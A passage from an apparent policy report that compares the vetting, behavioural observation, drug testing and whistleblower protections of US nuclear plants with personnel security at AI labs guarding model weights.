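People who have not passed an assessment, such as visitors and temporary repair staff, can enter sensitive areas with an escort who knows what work they are there to do. The IAEA warns that escorting is not enough to protect computer systems, so an AI lab can't rely on escorts instead of vetting as much as a nuclear plant can.

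### Unescorted access at US nuclear plants

The main US rule is 10 CFR 73.56, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. It covers everyone who enters the protected parts of a plant without an escort. It also covers people whose jobs would let them harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even if they never visit.

The company that runs the plant can't begin any check without the applicant's signed consent. Applicants can withdraw consent later, but this ends their application, and other plants can see that they withdrew. The checks are:

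| Check | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Validate the applicant's Social Security number and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status. Compare these with the fingerprint results if available |
| Work history | Cover the past three years: every employer in the most recent year, and the longest-held job in each month of the other two |
| Credit | Review the full credit history and look for fraud or misuse of a Social Security number |
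| Character | Question references, who can't be close relatives or members of the same household |
| Criminal record | Evaluate the entire record, using an FBI fingerprint check |
| Psychology | Give a standardized test, and add a clinical interview if the scores raise concerns or the job is critical |

If a former employer doesn't provide information within three business days, the company has to document this and confirm the job through another source. It also has to find out what applicants did while unemployed. Applicants who say they were studying need grades that show they took part in their classes. A false statement or an omission, such as not mentioning that another plant refused them access, is enough to deny access.

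A "reviewing official" at the company decides whether to grant access. The official can refuse as soon as something disqualifying turns up, but can grant access only after evaluating every item. Reviewing officials, psychologists and the clerks who handle the files also need vetting, since a corrupt reviewer could let in anyone.

Rejected applicants have a right to learn why they were rejected, add information and get an impartial internal review, though the managers who review the decision work for the company that made it. Applicants can't enter the plant during the review. This right is especially important in the nuclear industry because plants share their decisions. Someone rejected by one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, without completing the whole initial process there, so one mistake could end a welder's career.

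The company must update the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for certain critical jobs. These include security managers, armed guards, reactor operators, network administrators and the IT staff who secure the plant's networks. People in these jobs also need a new psychological assessment at least every five years. If the company misses a deadline, it has to withdraw the person's access until the checks are complete.

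### A proposal to loosen the rules

The requirements above were in force in July 2026, but they may soon change. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its rules, including those on reactor security. The resulting proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), would drop the repeat credit checks but keep the initial one, and move detailed instructions on verifying identity from the rule into guidance. It would also have a plant's vetting program audited every 36 months instead of every 24. The comment period closed on July 27, and no final rule appears to have followed.

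Another change would let plants repeat their own checks less often if they enroll in a service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which automatically notifies subscribers of new criminal activity by someone who has been through a fingerprint check. This looks like an improvement because, under the present rule, an employee who conceals an arrest could keep access for years before the next check, while an alert might arrive within days.

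The case for dropping the repeat credit checks is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues, based on operating experience, that the checks "add little value" and that criminal record updates and observation by colleagues reveal problems more effectively. That may well be true for the average employee. But debt is one of the few motives that shows up in records before a person has done anything wrong, while a criminal record appears only afterwards.

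The wider package, which also covers guards, drug testing and exercises, has drawn sharper disagreement. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission chairman Ho Nieh said the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said the clear objective was to save reactor owners money. The commission estimates that the package would save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

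The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already allows lighter vetting at some newer plants. These plants still run a background investigation and an initial credit check, but they don't have to do psychological assessments, and they can wait ten years before updating a person's FBI record. The June proposal would extend this option to other reactors whose owners can show that sabotage could not succeed even if no guard or operator intervened. This follows the graded approach, since an insider at such a plant could do less harm.

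### Nuclear weapons work

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons complex, runs a stricter system under 10 CFR Part 712. People with access to certain materials, nuclear explosive devices, facilities and programs must meet "the highest standards of reliability and physical and mental suitability", according to the purpose clause in Lexaris' *Human Reliability Program*. The department created the system in 2004 by merging two older programs.

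Candidates need a Q access authorization, the Department of Energy's highest clearance, which follows a federal background investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* also requires signed releases and yearly training. Supervisors and doctors review each person at the start and then every year, according to the department's *What Is the HRP?*. At a power plant, by comparison, most employees have a second psychological assessment only if their access lapses.

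The department amended Part 712 in late June or early July 2026, according to *Human Reliability Program* in the online Code of Federal Regulations, so some details may have changed. Before the amendment, everyone in the program also needed a yearly management evaluation and a yearly security review by the department, according to the legal website FindLaw. Candidates could not have used a hallucinogen in the previous five years, and they faced random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months.

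A government official decides who gets certified, while at a power plant the company decides. People who lose their certification can ask for reconsideration or a hearing, and Counsel Stack's *Human Reliability Program* lists separate sections of the regulation for these procedures.

Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph (lie detector) test. The Department of Energy notes that this evaluation is no longer a general requirement, and that each site designates the positions that need it.

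### Why most people who fail a check are honest

Suppose a site has 3,000 staff, 3 of whom would steal if they got the chance. A check catches 80 percent of would-be thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. On average, it will flag 2.4 would-be thieves and about 150 honest staff, so a person who is flagged has roughly a 1 in 63 chance of being a would-be thief.

This happens because thieves are rare. Even if the check caught all three, 98 percent of the people it flagged would be honest. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects every search for something rare.

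The site could run a second check on everyone who failed the first. If the second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 9 people would fail both, including about 2 thieves. But only 64 percent of thieves would fail both. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since an honest person with a chaotic past may look bad in both a credit report and an interview.

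The check lowers the share of would-be thieves from 1 in 1,000 among all staff to about 1 in 4,700 among those who pass. If the site gave 300 people access to its most valuable target, the chance that at least one was a would-be thief would be about 26 percent without the check and 6 percent with it. A check can therefore remove most of the risk even if almost everyone it flags is innocent.

Crude checks make more sense before hiring than as a regular sweep of existing staff, because they do less harm to the honest people who fail them. A company that turns away 150 applicants loses some good hires, but if it suspends 150 current employees, or treats them as suspects, it could lose the trust of the whole workforce. The 80 and 5 percent figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows the real error rates of background investigations, because most people who would steal under the right circumstances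 never do.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, makes a similar calculation. It imagines 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph more accurate than its committee thought likely in real screening. If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would fail too. Setting it so that only about 40 loyal employees failed would let 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees.

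The same report found that polygraphs work better in criminal investigations, where the examiner asks about a specific incident. If the person has not trained to beat the test, the results are well above chance though far from perfect. Screening is harder because the examiner must ask general questions about acts that may never have happened. The committee also accepted that the test may deter some people and lead others to confess, but only if they believe it works, so this benefit presumably shrinks as more people learn of the committee's findings. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed his lie detector tests.

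### Koeberg, and the limits of a clean record

Bunn and Sagan argue against relying on background checks because the checks often miss warning signs, and because even completely trustworthy employees can later become a threat, especially if someone coerces them.

The bombing of South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station in December 1982 shows that a background check may have little to find, even in someone who goes on to attack the plant. The bomber, Rodney Wilkinson, was a white South African fencing champion. He later told the journalist David Beresford that he had worked at Koeberg during its construction and left with a set of its plans, which he took to the African National Congress. The organization asked him to carry out the attack himself, so he applied for work at the plant again and got it. He smuggled in four limpet mines, set the timers and fled the country. The explosions killed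 nobody but reportedly delayed the plant, which had not yet started operating, by about 18 months.

Wilkinson twice passed whatever checks he faced. A criminal record check would probably have found little on a national sportsman. When he applied the second time, the plant itself was an obvious former employer to consult, but evidently no one there had noticed that its plans were missing.

Questions about his politics might have exposed him, but many white South Africans opposed apartheid, and very few of them would have bombed a power station. In 1982, the South African state would have counted opposition to its racial laws as "an ideology of concern."

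Koeberg also bears on the US proposal. Full vetting must now be in place before nuclear fuel arrives at a new plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to move the deadline to the day the operator starts loading fuel into the reactor, because fresh fuel is no more dangerous on site than it was in transit. It has already allowed this at two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The reasoning is sound as far as the risk of a radioactive release goes, but Wilkinson attacked before the reactor had any fuel in it, and the damage was still enormous. During construction, a more patient saboteur could plant a defect that causes trouble only after the reactor starts. Construction sites would still have pre-employment screening under the proposal, so the risk depends largely on how thorough that screening is.

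A person can also change after an accurate check. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from the Russian plant Luch in 1992, had worked there for many years, and his managers trusted him. Bunn and Sagan say that in many cases outside the nuclear field, employees showed no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired. Vetting can't find a motive that doesn't exist yet, so operators also monitor people after they start work.

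Checks before hiring are still useful. They keep out some people who have stolen before or lied about their past, and they probably discourage others from applying. They also make it harder for an outside group to get someone inside, because the group has to find a recruit with a clean history who can do the job, or approach an existing employee who might report it. Bunn and Sagan want managers to keep screening, but also to keep their defenses against theft even when they believe that every employee is trustworthy.

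### What an AI lab may ask

US law requires nuclear plants to vet people and gives them access to records that other companies can't see. An AI lab mostly has the powers of an ordinary employer. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and employment verification. The gap between these checks and nuclear vetting is partly the labs' choice and partly a result of the law.

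The clearest legal difference between nuclear plants and AI labs is in how they can check criminal records. Congress gave nuclear plants access to the FBI's fingerprint records. Private employers without such a law usually depend on court records and commercial databases, which can miss offenses in places the applicant didn't mention. Nuclear plants also report the people in their access programs to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the US terrorist watchlist. In California, where several of the leading labs are based, most employers must make a conditional job offer before they ask about convictions.

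Employers can use psychological tests, but the law restricts how. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a test that can reveal a mental disorder counts as a medical examination. An employer can require one only after making an offer, and only if everyone entering the same type of job takes it. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants, though the evidence suggests polygraphs would add little to screening.

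California generally limits employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably run credit checks on its researchers. Screening for ideology would be much riskier, because California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. A lab there can read an applicant's public posts but can't demand the passwords to private accounts.

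A lab could lawfully copy much of what nuclear plants do. It could interview former employers and references, account for gaps in employment, check court records, and repeat the checks every few years for people with access to model weights. It could also let rejected staff have the decision reviewed. But it can't find out on its own whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service.

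Labs also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared record of people denied access. A researcher who leaves one lab after suspicious downloads could start at a competitor the next month, and the old employer may say nothing for fear of a defamation suit. A shared record would close this gap, but it would also copy the worst feature of the nuclear system, which is that one mistaken decision can count against a person everywhere they apply. Because there are only a handful of leading labs, a wrongly rejected researcher would have few other places to go.

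### Foreign-born researchers

Nationality raises the hardest legal and practical questions. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires such discrimination. A lab therefore can't decide on its own to limit access to its model weights to US citizens, although the government could require it to.

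Nationality would also be a poor warning sign. If 38 percent of the staff at the site with 3,000 staff and 3 would-be thieves came from one country, that group would have 1,140 members. Even if all three thieves belonged to it, the other 1,137 would be honest. Suspicion by nationality would miss people like Ames and Robert Hanssen, who were both born in the United States.

A subtler problem is that people who have moved between countries have fewer records to check. The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to document their attempts to get financial information from abroad when an applicant lacks seven years of US credit history. These attempts will often fail for reasons unrelated to the applicant. A lab that treats every missing record as a bad sign will reject honest foreigners more often than honest Americans, even if it never asks where anyone was born.

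### Applicants with stolen identities

North Korea has placed workers in US technology companies by having them apply for remote jobs under other people's names. Gekker and colleagues describe how these workers use stolen identities, AI-generated images and "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptops running so that the employee seems to be in the country.

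KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff in security, hired one of these workers in 2024. The applicant went through four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software soon after it arrived.

This is a failure of the identity check. A deeper investigation of character would only have given more reassurance about the wrong person. Fingerprints help only if the impostor or the real owner of the identity already has prints on file. Simpler measures may work better. A lab can meet new hires in person before giving them any access, inspect their identity documents, hand them their laptops directly, and ask a former manager to recognize them on a video call. The manager's contact details should come from the former company, since an impostor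 can supply a fake reference.

These steps are inexpensive, and they are lawful if the lab applies them to everyone. A lab with remote staff should probably take them first. They would not stop a skilled impostor willing to turn up in person, but such people are much rarer than those who can work under a false name from another continent.

### Clearances for lab staff

Gekker and colleagues propose that the government help labs with deeper vetting. One version would extend national security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles. Another would use selected parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. Either could have several levels that determine access to model weights and other sensitive systems. Investigators would look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and employment history, and repeat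 the inquiry periodically or when a person's access changed significantly.

The proposal came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. These rankings seem about right, since vetting is fairly cheap compared with redesigning a data center but can't be the main protection for the weights.

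Clearances would also let staff see classified warnings about the groups trying to get in. Some labs need cleared staff to bid for classified government work, so they mainly have to decide how far to extend a system they already use.

The most obvious drawback is losing talent. Ordinary US clearances are open only to citizens, with limited exceptions, and investigations can take many months. Requiring one for everyone near the weights would exclude a large share of the people who build them. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research and deter the best candidates. It can also create single points of failure, for instance if only one cleared engineer knows how to repair a critical system.

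The excluded researchers may also go to work for a rival. In 1950, the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist ties. Qian left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program.

Qian's case is extreme, but fear of suspicion can spread well beyond the people investigators question. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to several failed prosecutions of academics. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent around the end of the campaign, and about six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, and the scientists who answered may have been the most worried. Even so, a lab whose vetting seems to single out one group should expect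 some people in that group to go elsewhere.

Another objection is that clearances would give the government power over the labs. US courts have been very reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency who had contradicted the president's claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If a lab's researchers needed clearances to access their own models, a similar order could stop the lab's work without any new law, and the lab would have little chance of a remedy in court.

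Labs could reduce this risk by following the model used at US nuclear power plants, where the government sets the rules and supplies the FBI record but a company official decides who gets access. In the Human Reliability Program, by contrast, the government both investigates and decides. A statute could give labs access to FBI records and a limited answer from the intelligence agencies about a person's foreign ties. The agencies would still have some influence through that answer, especially if they refused to give reasons, so a rejected employee would need an appeal to someone outside both the agency and the lab.

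Leaving the decision to companies also has a weakness, because a lab in a hurry to hire a famous researcher has a strong incentive to overlook a warning sign. The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to have their vetting programs audited about every two years, and federal inspectors can also examine the programs. AI labs currently have no equivalent inspector.

Most of these drawbacks grow with the number of people who need vetting. If only 50 people had direct access to the weights, as under RAND's Level 3 benchmark, intensive vetting would be a modest burden, and a lab could probably find enough candidates willing to accept it. Vetting 3,000 people that way would change the whole company. A lab that wants strict vetting should therefore first reduce the number of people with access.

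## Noticing when a trusted employee changes

Researchers working for the US Defense Department studied more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War. Nearly all of the spies seem to have joined the government with no plan to betray it. Some said they had treated the five years between routine reinvestigations as a chance to misbehave.

The IAEA recommends periodic reassessments and relies mainly on colleagues to notice changes between them. It says managers should learn to recognize worrying behavior and know whom to tell. Everyone on site should know what the threats are and how to report something suspicious, including attempts to intimidate them, because the site can't protect an employee from blackmail that no one has reported.

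If an employee's personal circumstances raise doubts, the operator can reduce their access or take away their management duties until it has reassessed the employee. These options are useful because a manager who can only dismiss someone or do nothing will usually do nothing until the evidence is overwhelming.

The guide also treats morale as a security measure. It says employees "should" have good working conditions, rewards and recognition, but that operators "may" consider helping staff in financial, medical or psychological trouble. The weaker wording for help is odd, since an employee with large debts and a sick child is an obvious target for a recruiter.

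### The duty to watch and report at US plants

Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 73.56, everyone with unescorted access to a US nuclear power plant must watch their colleagues for behavior that could threaten the plant's safety or security, and report it. This is called behavioral observation. They take a course and pass an exam before they get access, and repeat the course or the exam about once a year. Supervisors also review each person annually, and must interview anyone they rarely see.

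Part 26 of the same regulations adds rules on fitness for duty, the ability to work safely and reliably. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Behavioral observation* (2008) covers signs of illegal drugs, drinking on site or on duty, and impairment "from fatigue or any cause" that could put the public at risk. A technician who has slept for only three hours is therefore reportable, just as a drunk one is. This broad scope probably makes reporting easier, because saying that a colleague looks exhausted feels less like an accusation than saying they look drunk.

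The training exam for Part 26 has a pass mark of 80 percent. According to the eCFR, it must include at least one question on each of ten subjects, such as recognizing drugs, noticing changes in behavior and referring a colleague for help.

### Drug and alcohol tests

The eCFR's *Drug and alcohol testing*, as of July 2026, lists five occasions when plants test people: before granting them access, when there are signs of substance abuse, after certain accidents that human error may have caused, during follow-up after a violation, and at random.

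The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people in the program. Someone tested one week can be selected again the next, so some people are tested several times a year. At the minimum rate, about 61 percent of workers would go through a given year without a random test, but only 8 percent would go through five years without one. Collectors also have to work some nights, weekends and holidays, so drug users can't count on any shift being free of tests.

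The minimum penalties depend on more than the test result:

| Violation | Minimum loss of access |
|---|---|
| First confirmed positive test | 14 days |
| Second confirmed positive test | 5 years |
| Resigning after a first positive test, before the company acts | 5 years |
| Using or possessing illegal drugs, or drinking, in the protected area | 5 years |
| Trying to cheat on a test, or refusing one | Permanent |

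An employee who tests positive for the first time can return to work once a substance abuse expert finds them fit, and then normally faces at least 15 unannounced tests over three years. Resigning carries a much heavier penalty than staying, which makes it hard to leave quietly for another plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would halve the random testing rate to 25 percent for most plant employees. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the rate would remain 50 percent for contractors, vendors and employees in critical roles. At the lower rate, about 29 percent of workers would go five years without a random test. The commission bases the change on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees. The data support testing contractors more, but they don't show that halving the tests for employees is harmless,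 since employees may test positive so rarely partly because they expect to be tested.

The same proposal would let plants use saliva instead of urine for every kind of drug test. Each year, 25 to 30 percent of drug testing violations are attempts to cheat, usually by submitting a substitute sample, such as synthetic urine. Cheating is much harder when a collector watches the person give the sample.

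Drug testing is a rather indirect defense against insider adversaries. It can reveal an addiction that a criminal might exploit, but nothing in the public accounts suggests it would have stopped the thief at Luch or the bomber at Koeberg.

### From a coworker's report to a decision on access

Suppose a technician notices that a colleague has become withdrawn, asks about safety pumps that have nothing to do with their job, and has said that management "will be sorry". The technician can tell a supervisor, another manager named in the plant's procedures, or the reviewing official, who makes the company's access decisions. A supervisor who receives the report has to pass it on promptly and can't choose to ignore it.

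The reviewing official must then use everything in the file to reassess the colleague's access and choose which checks to repeat. If there is reason to doubt that the colleague is trustworthy or reliable, the official must suspend or end the colleague's access during the investigation. Signs of substance abuse lead to a drug test. If the problem may be medical, the official can ask a qualified professional whether the colleague is fit to work, and access can continue with treatment.

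The eCFR sets no deadline for deciding on a coworker's report, although an official who learns that an employee has reported their own arrest must reassess that employee the same day. Its passage on behavioral observation also does not require anyone to tell the technician what happened. Withholding the outcome protects the colleague's privacy, but a technician who hears nothing may conclude that reporting is pointless.

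Under Part 26, if a plant suspends someone over an unconfirmed result from its own drug screening and the outside laboratory then clears them, the person loses no pay, and the plant must remove anything from their records that could link them to the suspension. Companies could sensibly do the same for people they suspend over a coworker's report and later clear. Colleagues would then have less reason to fear that an honest mistake would ruin someone.

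### Sharif Mobley and Fort Hood

Sharif Mobley, an American laborer, worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, carrying supplies and doing maintenance. The plants gave him unescorted access, though not to their vital areas. In March 2010, Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda and accused him of shooting a guard during an escape attempt.

According to Bunn and Sagan, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission report later found that Mobley had called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules already required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none reported these remarks.

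Nothing public suggests that Mobley harmed any of the plants, and a coworker could have taken the comment about holy war for a bad joke. But under the rules, the reviewing official decides whether it was a joke. Mobley also moved between sites, so each group of coworkers may have heard only a few of the remarks.

Reporting alone would not have been enough at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas where Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people in November 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombers in front of peers and supervisors for years. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why nobody acted. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look like discrimination. Every formal evaluation of Hasan was positive, and the army destroyed its more detailed local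 files whenever someone transferred. His colleagues at the Walter Reed hospital also knew that he would soon transfer and no longer be their responsibility. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was following up on the emails.

Nuclear plants have partial solutions to these failures. One official has to act on each report, and plants share their decisions on access. The fear of discriminating is harder to remove, but training can help by teaching people to report threats of violence but not religious or political views.

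### Why coworkers keep quiet

Bunn and Sagan cite US defense research showing that people systematically underreport signs of insider problems. Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies studied this for the Defense Department in 2003 through interviews and focus groups. Employees were willing to report apparent spying, but tended to regard a colleague's drinking or debts as private. The research center behind the study later built a reporting system around a short list of behaviors with a clear link to security, and the Defense Department adopted it.

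People also commonly stay silent because they dislike informing on others, fear retaliation, or worry that a colleague will lose their job. They also assume that someone else will report the problem, especially when many people know about it.

Interviews can reveal why people hesitate to report, but they are a poor way to predict how often people will. In a university experiment on sexual harassment, only 20 percent of the participants who had said they would report it did so, even though reporting took little more than a click. Sites should expect staff surveys to overstate how many people would report a colleague.

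A legal duty to report concerns makes reporting easier to justify to colleagues, because employees can say they had no choice. Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas in NTI's 2026 count impose one. Mobley's coworkers had this duty too, so the count is weak evidence of how many people follow it. NTI also suggests that the unsolved sabotage at Doel points to an inadequate reporting process. That may be true, but the lack of enough evidence for a charge doesn't show that any coworker had noticed anything.

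### Why warning signs look clearer afterwards

Bunn and Sagan cite a 2008 Carnegie Mellon University study of computer sabotage by insiders. It found that in 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or coworkers had worried about the insider before the attack, but the organization had ignored the signs. In 92 percent of the cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a firing, demotion, transfer or dispute with the employer.

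The cases came from a joint project with the US Secret Service that examined 49 acts of sabotage committed between 1996 and 2002. No whole number of cases out of 49 rounds to 97 percent, so that figure presumably covers only the cases with enough information.

The larger problem is that the study looked only at people who had carried out an attack, so it can't show how many harmless employees also worry their coworkers. Suppose investigators examined ordinary employees just as carefully and found concerning behavior in 30 percent of them. If 1 employee in 1,000 were a future saboteur, an employee who showed such behavior would have about a 1 in 310 chance of being one. If investigators found it in 97 percent of ordinary employees, that chance would stay at 1 in 1,000.

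Hindsight makes this worse, because coworkers who look back after an attack treat a gloomy remark as a warning when they would otherwise have forgotten it. The figures also come from sabotage, which is often an act of anger, while a spy or thief who hopes to keep the job for years has good reason to seem content.

A study that identified employees with warning signs and followed them for years would provide better evidence, but serious cases are too rare for this to work. The roughly 200 convicted spies came from more than 20 million Americans who had held security clearances, or about 1 in 100,000. Researchers probably can't build a reliable statistical model of who will become a spy.

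Weak signs can still justify a mild response, such as a conversation, an offer of help or two weeks with less access, because these do little harm to an innocent person compared with dismissal. The figure on bad events at work is also useful because the company often knows about those events in advance. It can reduce someone's access just before telling them they have lost their job, without having to judge their character.

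### Help and discontent

Bunn and Sagan say reducing discontent is neither very difficult nor very expensive. They recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses. They admit that nobody knows how much discontent adds to the risk of something as serious as stealing nuclear material.

More recent evidence points the same way but is weak. In a small survey that Carnegie Mellon researchers published in 2016, organizations whose staff felt supported tended to have fewer insider incidents. This could be partly because companies became less supportive after an incident. A 2021 survey by 1Password found that 59 percent of burned-out employees said they followed security rules, compared with 80 percent of the others. The answers are self-reported and 1Password has a commercial interest because it sells password software, but the result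 suggests that looking after staff may also reduce carelessness.

US nuclear power plants must offer their employees confidential counseling and treatment referrals. According to the eCFR, a plant can't require the counselors to routinely report who came to them voluntarily, but the counselors must tell the plant if someone poses an immediate hazard, for example because they are likely to hurt themselves or others. This seems right, because if asking for help put people's jobs at risk, those with the most serious problems would hide them.

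People often fear asking for help more than the risk warrants. The agency that handles most US security clearances reported in 2022 that only about 5 people in 100,000 are refused a clearance or lose it solely because of a psychological condition. Employers could include that figure in their training.

Plants don't have to offer the counseling to contractors' employees, even though they test positive for drugs and alcohol more often than the plants' own employees. Including them could be a cheap first step toward reducing insider risk.

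### What AI labs could copy

An AI lab could adopt much of this system without new legislation. It could name one official to receive every report, require managers to pass reports on, and offer confidential help. Temporarily reducing an employee's access is also easier at a lab than at a nuclear plant, because an engineer who loses access to the model weights for two weeks can often keep working on something else.

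Observation is harder when people work from home. The eCFR's rules for some new US reactors allow observation by video, but a manager who sees someone on a screen for half an hour a week will still miss a lot. A nuclear rule requires supervisors who have little contact with someone to interview them. Labs could do the same, and could hold the interviews in person for people with access to the weights.

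The defense research suggests giving staff a short list of specific things to report. A lab's list might include a colleague asking to borrow a login, keeping an unexplained copy of the weights, hiding a second job with a competitor or threatening violence, but it should leave out general impressions such as "seems unhappy."

Outside pressure also belongs on the list. An engineer with relatives in an authoritarian country may get a call from that country's security service. If the lab responds by permanently moving the engineer off important work, the next person who gets such a call probably won't report it.

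Random drug tests are mostly not worth copying at AI labs. A researcher who makes a mistake after drinking can usually correct it the next day, unlike a reactor operator. California courts have also generally limited random testing to safety-sensitive jobs, and since 2024 state law has restricted what most employers can do about cannabis use outside work. Random testing might still make sense for armed guards and some data center technicians.

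### Telling a critic from a threat

Discontent at an AI lab is often about whether the lab is behaving safely. An employee who believes the company is hiding a dangerous test result may be angry with its leaders, read documents outside their project and contact people in government. Someone preparing to steal the weights might do the same. A program that looks for discontent will therefore tend to find people who are raising safety concerns, and managers may welcome a reason to remove them.

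Federal law has long barred nuclear employers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns, but employers can use a fitness-for-duty program to do so. In 1996, the US Secretary of Labor found that Florida Power & Light had ordered an engineer to undergo a psychological evaluation in retaliation for raising safety concerns.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. The company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety document shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that managers had been angry about an earlier memo to the board on weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI said that raising concerns had not led to the dismissal.

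California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives critics some protection. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, and must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The updates are an improvement on the nuclear rule on coworkers' reports, which doesn't require any reply.

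The law's main weakness is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, and it may not cover an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal decision. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill on AI whistleblowers that also covered contractors.

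SB 53 helps distinguish a critic from a thief because it protects people who give information to particular recipients. It protects an employee who reports a hidden test result to the attorney general, but almost certainly not someone who uploads the weights to a private server, however sincere their motives. A separate federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

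An insider adversary could also file a safety complaint to protect themselves from dismissal. Under SB 53, a lab can still dismiss them if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway for legitimate reasons. Good records of what the person copied would matter more in such a case than any judgment of their loyalty.

### Limits on the use of monitoring data

A lab's automated computer monitoring can reveal a theft, but its logs may also reveal who wrote to a regulator. Under Part 26, a plant needs a worker's written permission to use their urine sample for a DNA test or any other purpose not in the regulations. A lab could similarly promise to use security logs only to investigate threats to its models, systems and people, and never for performance reviews or to find out who criticized the company.

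A promise is easy to break in private, so the lab would need procedures to enforce it. Before security staff read an employee's messages, the lab could require them to write down a specific reason, such as an unexplained transfer of model weights, and get approval from someone outside that employee's management chain. The safety reporting channel should run on a system whose logs the security team can't read.

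The hardest part is protecting people who report anonymously. Before the lab suspends someone, it would be good to check whether they have recently raised a safety concern, but that requires someone to know who raised it. An outside ombudsman could keep a list of people who raised concerns and were willing to share their names, and review any suspension of someone on it. People who stay fully anonymous would not have this protection.

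The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. Anthropic also publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. But in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Others may have done so since.

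OpenAI's handling of leaks shows why limits on data matter. The Information reported in February 2026 that the company's security staff were feeding news stories about OpenAI into a special version of ChatGPT, which could search internal documents, Slack messages and emails to suggest possible sources. Companies may look for leaks of trade secrets, and SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to the press. But the same tool could probably find an employee who had gone to the attorney general, and employees can't check whether anyone uses it that way.

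Some employees do criticize their companies openly. In October 2025, after OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great", and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". Achiam stayed at OpenAI and later became its chief futurist. A junior engineer with the same doubts might reasonably expect less tolerance.

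## Limiting what each person can reach

Vetting and observation both miss people, so the IAEA also tells operators to arrange their sites to limit what an insider adversary can do alone. A technician whose badge opens every door does nothing unusual until the theft itself. Compartmentalization makes a malicious act harder to complete, and the insider will probably have to step outside their normal job to do it, which colleagues and alarms can detect.

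### Areas, duties, time and information

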